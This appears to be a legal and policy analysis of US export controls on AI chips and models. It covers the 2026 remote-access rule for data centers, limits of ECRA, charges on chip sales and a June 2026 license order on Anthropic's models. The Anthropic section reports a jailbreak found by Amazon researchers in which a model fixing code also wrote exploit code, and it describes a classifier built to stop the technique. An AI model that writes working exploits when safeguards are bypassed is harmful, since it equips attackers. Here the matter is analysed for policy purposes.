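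The other main change is the end-use control on data centers that serve companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries. It applies above 12 million TPP:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = 758 H100s

This is less than half of what the diffusion rule would have let an ordinary buyer in a capped country receive each year without a license. But the diffusion rule mainly restricted where chips were located, while the new control restricts who uses them. It applies in every foreign country, including the 18 partners, if the seller knows that the chips will go to such a data center. In export law, knowing includes being aware of a high probability that they will.

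An operator can't avoid the control by dividing its chips between buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that the bureau combines "linked data centers", sites that share resources and balance work as a single system. The control also applies to chips an operator already has. If a company in India bought 2,000 H100s to serve local banks and later wanted to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Shanghai, it would need a license for the change of use, even though no chip had moved. The usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of American content does not apply.

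These provisions depart from the bureau's earlier position on cloud computing. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, the bureau concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its regulations. In the alert's interpretation, the new rule narrows that position without overturning it.

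The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a customer, because it does not consider them the same security threat. Chinese retailers and social media companies can therefore keep renting chips abroad for this purpose. The exemption will be hard to police because customers can use many of the same chips to train language models without the operator seeing it.

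The bureau also threatened governments that tolerate evasion. It may restrict imports from their countries, require licenses for more chips, or lower their standing in the export control system. The diffusion rule had offered governments a larger cap in return for cooperation, while the new rule relies more on penalties.

### What the rule's authorship implies

The bureau said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual because agencies normally present the rules they issue as their own. The statement suggests that the bureau did not make the main choices, such as which countries to add and how much computing to allow. The bureau may also have wanted to distance itself from a rule that some companies and foreign governments were bound to dislike.

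The statement may exaggerate how little the bureau did. Shortly before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that Commerce was completing the rule and that the rule could help the department answer its critics. The text also relies on concepts the bureau had developed over four years, including TPP, the 3A090 entry and the test of where a company's ultimate parent is headquartered. Whoever drafted the rule needed the bureau's specialists or a thorough knowledge of their work.

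Treasury had its own reasons to take part. To enforce financial sanctions, it often has to trace who owns a company, and the new rule requires chip sellers and data centers to trace ownership too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also led trade talks with China in 2025, so his department had an interest in how far a new control on Chinese companies would go.

Commerce issued the rule under ECRA, so it is legally Commerce's rule. The bureau has to answer exporters' questions, process the license applications and receive the reports on sales to American companies. If its statement is accurate, the bureau is now carrying out a policy that others designed.

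### First reactions

The rule came out while Congress was investigating how Nvidia's chips had reached Chinese users. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called it the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, who had stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive days earlier. Singapore's government was reviewing the rule, according to *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (EconoTimes, 2026).

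Lawyers who advise the affected companies criticized the rule. Morrison Foerster says parts of it were unexpected and will have major consequences for many industries. The firm urges companies to consider commenting on the 12 million TPP threshold and the method for combining linked sites. Some older data center projects gave Chinese companies remote access, and the firm calls the bureau's claims about the legal status of those projects "contestable." This matters to operators that relied on the bureau's earlier opinions when they signed those companies as customers.

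The public can comment until January 19, 2027. Data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17 to obtain a license, so they will probably have to apply before they know whether the bureau will change the rule.

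## What export-control law does not reach

ECRA's central section, *Authority of the President* in the U.S. Code, gives the president two kinds of power, and neither obviously covers renting out a computer. The first is control over the export, reexport and in-country transfer of "items", which are commodities, software and technology. To use it, the bureau has to identify an item and show that someone shipped it, released it or put it to a new use. The second is control over certain activities of US persons.

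The second power applies to what Americans do, even if they use nothing on the control list. An American engineer who helps a foreign government build missiles needs a license, and the bureau must refuse it if the help would make a material contribution. But this power covers only a short list of subjects, which does not include AI development: nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, plants that make chemical weapons precursors, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and foreign military, security or intelligence services.

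The bureau has stretched the list before to cover chipmaking, which isn't on it either. In October 2022 it gave public notice that Americans needed a license to help advanced chip plants in China, reasoning that the chips could end up in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence work. American engineers at those plants had to stop work within days or apply for a license. The same reasoning would cover an American cloud company that trained a model for a Chinese intelligence service, but it would be much harder to apply to one that rented chips to a Chinese bank.

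### Renting chips instead of buying them

The bureau's 2009 and 2014 opinions had placed rented computing power outside its regulations. The customer sends data and gets results back while the processor stays where it is, so on this view the provider sells a service and exports no item. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, US export controls therefore did not stop data centers from serving customers in countries where the chips required an export license.

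The bureau first tried to limit such rentals with existing end-use controls. On May 13, 2025, the day it abandoned the diffusion rule, it issued guidance on the use of advanced chips, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reported. The bureau warned that exporters might need a license to supply a foreign cloud provider if they knew it would train models for Chinese companies for use in weapons or military intelligence, but few exporters would know that much about a cloud provider's customers.

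In January 2026 the bureau tried license conditions in a rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register. The rule requires buyers to screen their customers and keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. Such conditions can govern conduct that ECRA does not regulate directly, because the buyer accepts them in exchange for the chips. But they have no effect on a data center that got its chips without a license.

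The November 2026 rule applies much more widely, but it still regulates the chip rather than the rental. It requires a license when a seller knows that a chip will go to a data center serving Chinese companies above the threshold, or when the operator later takes on such customers. ECRA solidly supports the second requirement, because it defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country.

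The rule has a weaker legal basis for data centers that were already serving Chinese companies when it came out. Their chips had already arrived, and neither the use nor the users had changed, so it is hard to identify an export, reexport or transfer that requires a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security told these operators to get a license within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". The wording suggests that the bureau's leverage over them comes mainly from the chips they will want to buy next.

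The bureau calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones, since exporters already needed a license to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster treats the legal status of earlier remote access projects as open to dispute. If the existing controls also covered those projects, their operators may have broken the law, though they could reply that they had relied on the bureau's 2009 and 2014 advisory opinions. ECRA's savings clause also kept earlier "determinations" and other administrative actions in force until the government changed them. Lawyers could argue about whether an advisory opinion counts as such an action, but a judge would probably hesitate to punish a company for relying on one.

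The rule also leaves a gap inside the United States. A chip that an American cloud company buys from Nvidia and installs in Virginia never leaves the country. Taking on a new customer there isn't an in-country transfer, because ECRA defines that term to cover only transfers within a foreign country. A Chinese company that can no longer rent a large cluster in Singapore may therefore still be able to rent one in Virginia, unless financial sanctions or other restrictions apply.

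In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, a bill aimed at customers who were, in Gottheimer's words, "simply renting what they can't buy". It would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), a story from the news agency IANS. Reporting would be voluntary, so officials would learn least about the providers most willing to take such customers.

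### The Remote Access Security Act

A second bill, the U.S. House's *Remote Access Security Act*, would change ECRA itself to let the government control remote access to items as well as their export, reexport and transfer. The bureau would no longer need to find a shipment or a change of use before it could act. Depending on how it defined access, it might also be able to cover chips in American data centers.

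The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* page, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. The committee already had a companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), sponsored by two Republicans and two Democrats. The House bill was still with the committee in April 2026. It had probably not become law by November 30, when Nvidia was still calling for legislation to give the new remote access rules a firmer legal basis.

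Congress often passes export-control measures as part of its annual defense bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move in July to add three such measures. These appear to have been the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, not the remote access bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the defense bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Lawmakers still had to agree on a final text.

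The bill could also be used against the bureau in court. In *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator Dave McCormick's office, the sponsors justified the bill on the grounds that ECRA "does not explicitly address remote access". A data center operator challenging the November rule could quote them and add that 369 members of the House voted to supply a power the bureau says it already has. The bureau could answer that judges give little weight to a later Congress's view of an earlier law, and that its rule controls chips, which ECRA does address explicitly.

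### Training a model at home

A company that trains and runs its model in the United States exports nothing, apart from the occasional deemed export. The bureau therefore cannot use export rules to limit the size of a training run, require safety tests before it starts or delay it until officials are satisfied.

ECRA lets the commerce secretary demand information from US persons, but only what is "necessary to carry out" the act. Questions about who received a shipment fit that limit easily, but those about how an American developer tests a model for its own use in America do not. This helps explain why the bureau used the Defense Production Act for its 2024 survey.

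On a very broad reading, the second power covers training a model that could help its users design a pathogen. ECRA requires Americans "wherever located", including those in the United States, to get a license for activities that "may support the design" of biological weapons, among other things. This reading has serious weaknesses. Elsewhere the act refers to activities relating to "specific" weapons, while a general-purpose model relates to no weapon in particular. The reading would also cover domestic sales of biology textbooks and laboratory equipment, and courts have been reluctant to find a power that large in a few words of an old statute.

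The bureau has had more success attaching domestic obligations to foreign sales, such as the duty to account for American shipments of chips sold to China. A developer that sells nothing abroad never has to accept such terms.

### Publishing a model

The EAR do not apply to most "published" software and technology, meaning material that anyone can get and pass on without restriction. A developer that posts a model's weights on a public website therefore generally needs no license, even though people in every country can download them. The diffusion rule exempted open weights for policy reasons, but controlling them would also have been legally difficult.

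The exclusion for published material comes mostly from the bureau's own regulations, and the bureau could narrow it by rule. It has done so for some encryption software, which stays controlled even after publication. Some developers release model weights under terms that restrict who may use or share them, and the bureau could argue that those weights don't meet its definition of "published".

A statutory limit is harder to avoid. ECRA bars the bureau from restricting exports that are protected by the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets presidents restrict foreign transactions during a declared emergency. IEEPA exempts "informational materials" in any format, such as publications, films and artworks. The president can override a separate exemption for humanitarian donations through a formal determination, but ECRA provides no similar override for informational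 materials.

Nobody knows whether model weights qualify for the statute's exemption for informational materials. Weights literally carry information, and the statute's list of examples is open-ended. The exemption can also defeat a rule aimed at a technology company. In 2020 two federal judges blocked Commerce Department restrictions on TikTok largely because people use the app to exchange informational materials. But people run weights like other software rather than read them, and the exemption excludes material that older export-control law controlled on security grounds.

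The First Amendment raises a similar problem. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued over the need for a license to publish his encryption code. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the bureau relaxed its rules in January 2000. Another appeals court held that year that source code is protected speech, but left open whether security concerns could still justify restricting it. Programmers write source code to be read, so it is a stronger candidate for protection than model weights, the billions of numbers that a training run produces.

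### Charging for licenses

The government's 15 percent share of Nvidia's and AMD's chip sales to China and the 25 percent share that President Trump later set for the H200 face two legal obstacles. Under ECRA, "no fee may be charged in connection with" the submission, processing or consideration of a license application. The Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State."

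The government never published a full legal defense of the 15 percent. Soon after the deal became public, the White House press secretary said the Commerce Department was still working out its legality and mechanics. Officials could make only a weak case that the companies volunteered the money, because only the government can issue the license, and a company that must pay to get one has little choice. The case that the money was due on sales and not on applications is also weak, because a payment that decides whether an application succeeds surely has some connection with its "consideration".

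Calling the payment a fee for a service would not help either. In *United States v. United States Shoe* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbor tax on exports because the charge depended on the value of the cargo, not on how much the exporter used the harbor. A share of revenue has the same defect, since the bureau does roughly as much work on an application for $10 million worth of chips as on one for $100 million.

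The government's best argument may be that the constitutional ban protects only goods exported "from any State", and a chip shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a customer in China never enters one. That might put the payment outside the ban, but officials would still need a statute that authorizes it, and ECRA's wording suggests that ECRA does not.

The 25 percent charge has a firmer basis. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), in January 2026 the bureau moved applications for chips like the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, and the government raised tariffs on chips with the same performance. The law firm Pillsbury says an independent laboratory has to test the chips in the United States before they can go to China. Chips from Taiwan therefore arrive as imports, on which the government can collect a duty.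 Section 232, the trade law behind the tariff, has supported charges on imports since the Supreme Court upheld an oil import fee in 1976.

Once the chips enter the country, however, the government can no longer argue that they are not exported from a State. The tariff also exempts chips for American data centers and many other domestic uses, so it falls mainly on chips that leave again. A court that looked at how the duty works rather than its name could treat it as an export tax collected a few days early. The government would reply that the duty is due on arrival and that Congress has let presidents set such duties for national security reasons. That argument has merit, and the 25 percent charge is much more likely to survive than the 15 percent one.

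The companies that pay have the clearest right to sue but also the most to lose by annoying the agency that issues their licenses. They can pay first and seek a refund later, as companies did in the harbor tax case and in a 1996 case that IBM won over a tax on insurance for exports. Nvidia warned investors in August 2025 that a government request for part of its revenue could expose it to litigation.

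### Speed without much review

The Administrative Procedure Act requires most federal agencies to propose a rule, take comments and explain their choices before the rule takes effect. It also lets a company ask a judge to strike down a rule that is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's authority. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) exempts the bureau from nearly all of these provisions, as the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* sets out.

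The older export law had the same exemption, but in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* (2000), Congress also stated its intent that "to the extent practicable" the public should have a meaningful chance to comment before a rule took effect. Congress left that statement out of ECRA's section on procedure and instead required that two congressional committees receive advance notice of each change and an explanation of its purpose. Those committees can hold hearings, but they can't suspend a rule on their own.

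Companies can still argue that the bureau acted entirely outside its authority, but they rarely win. Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang, sued after the bureau put it on the Entity List over alleged forced labor, arguing that ECRA did not allow listings for human rights abuses. In 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the listing. The court held that because the company lacked the ordinary right of review, it had to show a clear and extreme violation of the statute, which the court thought it was unlikely to do.

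Under that standard, a judge who thought the bureau had read "in-country transfer" too broadly in the November rule might still have to let the rule stand, because a debatable reading is not an extreme violation. The Supreme Court's 2024 decision against deferring to agencies may not change this, because it relied on a section of the Administrative Procedure Act that does not apply to ECRA. Unlike most agencies, the bureau also does not have to defend its choice of threshold in court.

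The exemption is narrower for punishments. A company facing a civil penalty can get a formal hearing, and a criminal defendant gets a trial. The threat to cut off a data center's future chips involves neither, so an operator in Malaysia could lose its supply with almost no way to contest the decision.

Officials outside the bureau can also shape its rules more easily when no court is likely to ask for the reasoning behind them. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". ECRA lets the secretary consult other agencies and requires presidents to rely on several of them, so Treasury's role was probably lawful. But affected companies cannot use an ordinary lawsuit to find out why Treasury and the National Security Council chose the terms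 they did.

### Emergency powers

IEEPA covers some of what ECRA misses. Once the president declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the government can regulate transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, even if no item is exported. This covers transactions such as a Chinese company's contract to rent chips in Virginia. The bureau's 2024 proposal for cloud identity checks relied partly on this power.

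The president must renew each emergency every year. IEEPA also lacks ECRA's exemption from ordinary court review, so a cloud rule based on IEEPA would be easier to challenge than the November rule. IEEPA is of little use for the revenue payments, because the Supreme Court held in February 2026 that it does not authorize tariffs. It also provides no general way to supervise an American developer that trains its own model on its own chips, because no foreign party has an interest in that property.

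### What the bureau could do without Congress

The bureau could close most of the overseas rental gap on its own. It could lower the November threshold, narrow the exemption for recommender systems or require exporters to learn more about a data center's customers before shipping. It could also put closed model weights back on the control list, since a company that sends weights abroad is exporting software or technology in the ordinary sense. A rule on rentals inside the United States would need the president's emergency powers, but the government could start from a 2024 draft.

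The Remote Access Security Act would help most with chips that were already serving Chinese customers before November 2026, where the bureau's reading of ECRA is weakest. Open weights are harder to control because the First Amendment would limit both a bureau rule against publishing them and any move by Congress to remove the statutory exemption for informational materials.

Only Congress can give an agency the power to inspect or delay a dangerous training run at an American company; a new rule would not be enough. Congress could give that power to BIS or to another agency. It could also repeal ECRA's ban on license fees, but a tax on exports would require a constitutional amendment.

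## The June 2026 license order on Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The US government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for everyone, including Americans. The department withdrew the requirement 18 days later without publishing a rule.

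### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic had released the two models on June 9. They share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong protections against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer protections, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems, through a program called Project Glasswing.

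Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order as an is-informed letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Lutnick required an "individually-validated license" for any export or transfer of the models and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted in News Times. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

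On June 26 Lutnick dropped the requirement for Mythos 5, but only for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees. The list contained more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". He withdrew the remaining restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

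In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to stop the technique that had worried officials. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier stops the technique over 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Lutnick's final letter also recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

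The department obtained promises about future releases by imposing a license requirement and then lifting it. It probably could not have ordered the same commitments directly under ECRA.

### The reported trigger and the stated grounds

Press reports trace the order to Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that supplies it with computing power but also competes with it. Amazon's researchers had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

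The two sides disagreed about how serious the finding was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the technique could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique was essentially asking Fable 5 to read code and fix its flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company later reported that every other model it tested, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

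Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter on June 14, but many of them had probably not seen Amazon's report. The government has not published evidence for its view.

Lutnick's letter instead cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models, according to Freifeld (2026), a Reuters reporter who saw a copy. The letter gave no specific evidence of this risk.

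The stated reason does not match the reported trigger very well. A jailbreak works for an American criminal as well as for a foreign spy, so a rule based on nationality is an odd remedy. Such a rule makes more sense as a response to another reported worry, that people linked to China already had access to Mythos. Semafor reported that officials were concerned about a Glasswing partner, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. But Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautioned that the account of a China-linked group gaining access came from a single source. Anthropic also said the government had never raised the issue. If Chinese access was the main problem, it is also unclear why fixing Amazon's jailbreak did so much to end the dispute.

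Some observers suspected that the order was retaliation. In February the Pentagon had moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company wanted limits on military uses of its models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), a federal judge struck down one version of that label in August, partly on First Amendment grounds, and an appeals court upheld another in September. Neither ruling concerned the export order. The quick settlement is evidence against retaliation, but the government has not explained why it restricted only Anthropic's models if rival models could do the same things.

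### The two legal authorities

The letter relied on one regulation and one section of ECRA, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

The regulation, section 744.22 of the EAR, lets the bureau notify a company that specific exports need a license because they pose an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in certain countries. It applies to any item subject to US export law, even if the item is not on the control list. This was useful to the department because it had stopped enforcing the only control-list entry written for AI models, the diffusion rule's control on model weights.

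But the regulation covers users in a short list of countries, while the order applied to foreign nationals from every country. The government could reply that diversion can start anywhere, since a customer in France can pass a model's answers to someone in Russia. The same is true of nearly every export, though, so if that argument were enough, the list would hardly limit the bureau.

The other authority, section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, directs the department to control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. It expressly allows interim controls, including telling a person that a license is required, which fits an is-informed letter well. But the government is supposed to identify the technology first, through an interagency process that includes public comment.

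Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process (the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026)). He probably had not for these models, which were three days old. The bureau had named AI as a candidate in a 2018 request for comments, but that request asked the public about the whole field rather than identifying a particular technology within it.

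### Is using a model an export?

When a customer in Canada sends Fable 5 a question, the model's weights stay on the server where it runs, and only the answer travels to the customer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this exchange is probably not an export, nor a deemed export when the foreign customer is in the United States.

A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. The bureau explained in a 2016 rule that a release has to reveal the technology, and that theoretical or potential access is not enough. Someone who uses Fable 5 never sees its weights, architecture or source code. The bureau's old advisory opinions on cloud computing support the same view, and they were still on its website when the letter went out.

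The essay expects the government to argue that access to a model gradually gives away the technology through distillation, in which a rival sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The essay responds that engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations don't treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. It concludes that the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a release of technology either.

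The comparison works well for users inside the United States but less well for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export. The stronger argument for users abroad is that Anthropic sends them no copy of the model in any form. Distillation takes a very large number of questions, so the risk of it justifies limits on bulk use better than a ban on a single customer asking for help with a spreadsheet.

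The best reply to the essay is that the model's answers, rather than the model itself, may be controlled technology. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that export law defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If Fable 5 explains to a foreign customer how to build a controlled hacking tool, that explanation may qualify, and Anthropic has plainly released it. This is more than a theoretical possibility, because the control list covers technology for developing "intrusion software".

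This argument supports control over some answers, but most of what people ask a chatbot has nothing to do with controlled items. Rozenshtein recognizes that to justify a ban on all foreign access, the government also has to show that Anthropic's filters are too weak to block the dangerous answers. The legality of the order then depends largely on the disputed facts about the jailbreak. The intrusion software entry also has an exception for disclosing vulnerabilities, and finding flaws in order to fix them is close to that. Lutnick's letter named the models rather than a category of answers, and it did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone build.

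The order's legal basis was strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, because giving someone the weights releases the technology. But they were among the first people Lutnick exempted. Rozenshtein warned that keeping them away from the models could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. It argued that no statute authorized the order, that a model's output is informational material, and that Congress must clearly grant such a large power before an agency can claim it. The government withdrew the order a week later, so there was little left for a judge to block, and the main legal question went unanswered.

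### One office tests models and another holds the legal power

At a House hearing on July 14, Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said it was based on "our evaluation of the risks", as S&P Global (2026) reported. When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessing models was the job of CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department. No interagency review had taken place, and he said none was required. The departments that review license applications don't have to approve an is-informed letter.

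CAISI cannot order a company to change or withdraw a model. The bureau can stop a company from exporting, but Kessler's answer suggests that the bureau depends on CAISI to judge what a model can do. In his written testimony, Kessler asked Congress for more engineers to support enforcement and did not mention the June order. The commerce secretary oversees both offices and signed the letter himself.

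Developers may be more open under this arrangement because the testers have no power to punish them. But that benefit shrinks once a secretary can use the testers' findings to shut a model down. Developers also had no way to know in advance which findings would lead to a restriction. Hoefer identifies the main gap as the lack of a published standard that connects the results of the government's assessments to consequences.

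He describes two standards the government could adopt. It could restrict a model only if the model gives an adversary substantially more than existing tools do, which was essentially Anthropic's argument in June. Or it could restrict any model with a sufficiently dangerous capability, even if other models have it too. The first standard avoids pointless restrictions, but officials may find out too late that a model did offer something new, and they can't take back a capability once it has spread. The first standard is also harder to apply, because testers must know what every comparable model can do.

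The government has not published CAISI's findings. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the department acted on June 12 either despite CAISI's view of the old safeguards or before its own experts had reached that view. CAISI may have had other concerns that neither side has disclosed, but no public test result explains the order.

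Rasser, who works on technology policy at the Special Competitive Studies Project, treats the lack of a trusted evaluator and the lack of suitable legal authority as separate problems. CAISI had conducted more than 40 evaluations by July with about 30 staff, and had received about $30 million since 2024. Rasser proposes a new agency that could review an urgent claim within 72 hours, impose a temporary order and justify it in writing within 30 days. The agency could also match the remedy to the danger, for example by requiring a patch and closer monitoring for a minor jailbreak.

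The department had milder options even under existing law. It could have required licenses only for users in the countries listed in section 744.22. Anthropic could have screened for location much more easily than for nationality, although some users would have hidden where they were.

### The voluntary review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the letter. Under its voluntary review, developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get it early. The order explicitly creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

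| | Voluntary review | June 12 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Up to 30 days before release | Three days after release |
| Models covered | Those that classified tests identify as having advanced cyber capabilities | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| If the developer refuses | No penalty under the executive order | Civil and criminal penalties |
| Effect on American users | Possibly a later release | None in law, but a complete shutoff in practice |

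Officials had until August to develop the classified tests, so the review was not yet fully working when Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had still let the government test the model before release. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. If so, a developer can cooperate with the government, get its approval, and still receive an order days after releasing a model.

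The letter also made the voluntary review harder for other companies to decline. On June 26, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the order, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request and without any public license order. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer can still decline the review, but it then risks a shutdown that could hurt it far more than a month's delay, with little chance of quickly overturning the order in court.

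### Since June

The government does not appear to have used this power on a named model again. The Congressional Research Service's October 2026 update on the dispute listed no further license order on Anthropic's models, and no order on another developer's model had become public by early December. Is-informed letters are confidential, so others may have been sent. Customers would quickly notice if a letter took down a popular product, but they might never hear about one that kept an unreleased model from going abroad.

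Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that such letters often come before public restrictions. The bureau's 2022 letter to Nvidia preceded the first chip rule by about six weeks. Kessler told Congress in July that he expected public, industry-wide rules for evaluating frontier models, according to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026). Mayer Brown suggested that the bureau could list models above stated technical limits in 0Y521, a temporary category for items that have no regular entry. The bureau's November rule instead dealt with remote access to chips.

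Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are drafting their own standard for scoring jailbreaks by how much capability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. The June jailbreak would score low on added capability if Anthropic's account of it is accurate.

HSF Kramer reported that Anthropic has also updated its privacy policy to say it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. That information might let Anthropic obey a similar order in the future without cutting off its American customers.

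## How license applications for chips are decided

Applications to export chips normally go through an interagency review, and the regulations set a deadline for each step. The Commerce Department sent its June letter to Anthropic without such a review.

### From filing to decision

Under *Part 750*, the part of the EAR on processing applications, the Bureau of Industry and Security has nine days to act after it registers an application in its electronic system. In that time, it must check the classification, ask for any missing documents, and either decide the case itself or refer it to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Each department can waive its review for types of application that it doesn't need to see.

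Under the regulations, Energy concentrates mainly on nuclear risks, while Defense and State both look mainly at items controlled for national security and "regional stability". The bureau's licensing policy for AI chips comes under regional stability, so Defense and State have the most direct interest in chip applications, although Energy can review them too.

A department has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. If it recommends denial, it must cite a legal basis. If it doesn't answer in time, the bureau treats it as having no objection.

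When the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, whose chair is appointed by the commerce secretary. The chair hears the other members' views but decides alone. A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy and then to the Export Administration Review Board, which consists of the four departments' secretaries and is chaired by the commerce secretary. Both bodies decide by majority vote, and the last appeal is to the president.

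| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau's initial review | 9 | 9 |
| Other departments' recommendations | 30 | 39 |
| Decision by the Operating Committee's chair | 14 | 53 |
| Appeal to the Advisory Committee | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee's vote | 11 | 69 |
| Appeal to the Review Board | 5 | 74 |
| Review Board's vote | 11 | 85 |
| Appeal to the president | 5 | 90 |

The steps add up to exactly 90 days, the bureau's limit for deciding an application or referring it to the president. A Senate-confirmed official has to request a department's first appeal, and the department's head has to request the other two. A Defense Department analyst who thinks a chip sale is dangerous may therefore have to convince the secretary of defense that opposing it is worth a dispute with another cabinet member.

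Some delays don't count toward the 90 days, such as time spent waiting for the applicant's answers or for assurances from a foreign government. The count can also pause for a pre-license check, in which officials verify that the buyer is real and reliable. The bureau completed 54 of these checks in fiscal 2025, fewer than one for every 500 applications it processed.

Before refusing a license, the bureau must tell the exporter why and allow 20 days for a response. It can revoke a license without notice, and a false statement in the application voids the license from the start.

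A department that misses its deadline loses its say on the application. If the bureau misses the 90-day limit, however, the application stays pending. The exporter has little chance of forcing a decision, because ECRA exempts the bureau from most court review.

### What the other departments can see

In June 2025 GAO reported that reviewers at all three departments lacked easy access to relevant files. The bureau processes applications in its own unclassified system and sends them to the other departments through a classified one run by Defense. It keeps its background reports on foreign buyers on a separate classified website that few officials outside the bureau can open. Energy officials told GAO that they sometimes didn't know a report on a buyer existed.

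Some reviewers recommended denying applications because a formal dispute would make the bureau share more information. This wasted time, and it means that some recorded disagreements between the departments were really requests for documents.

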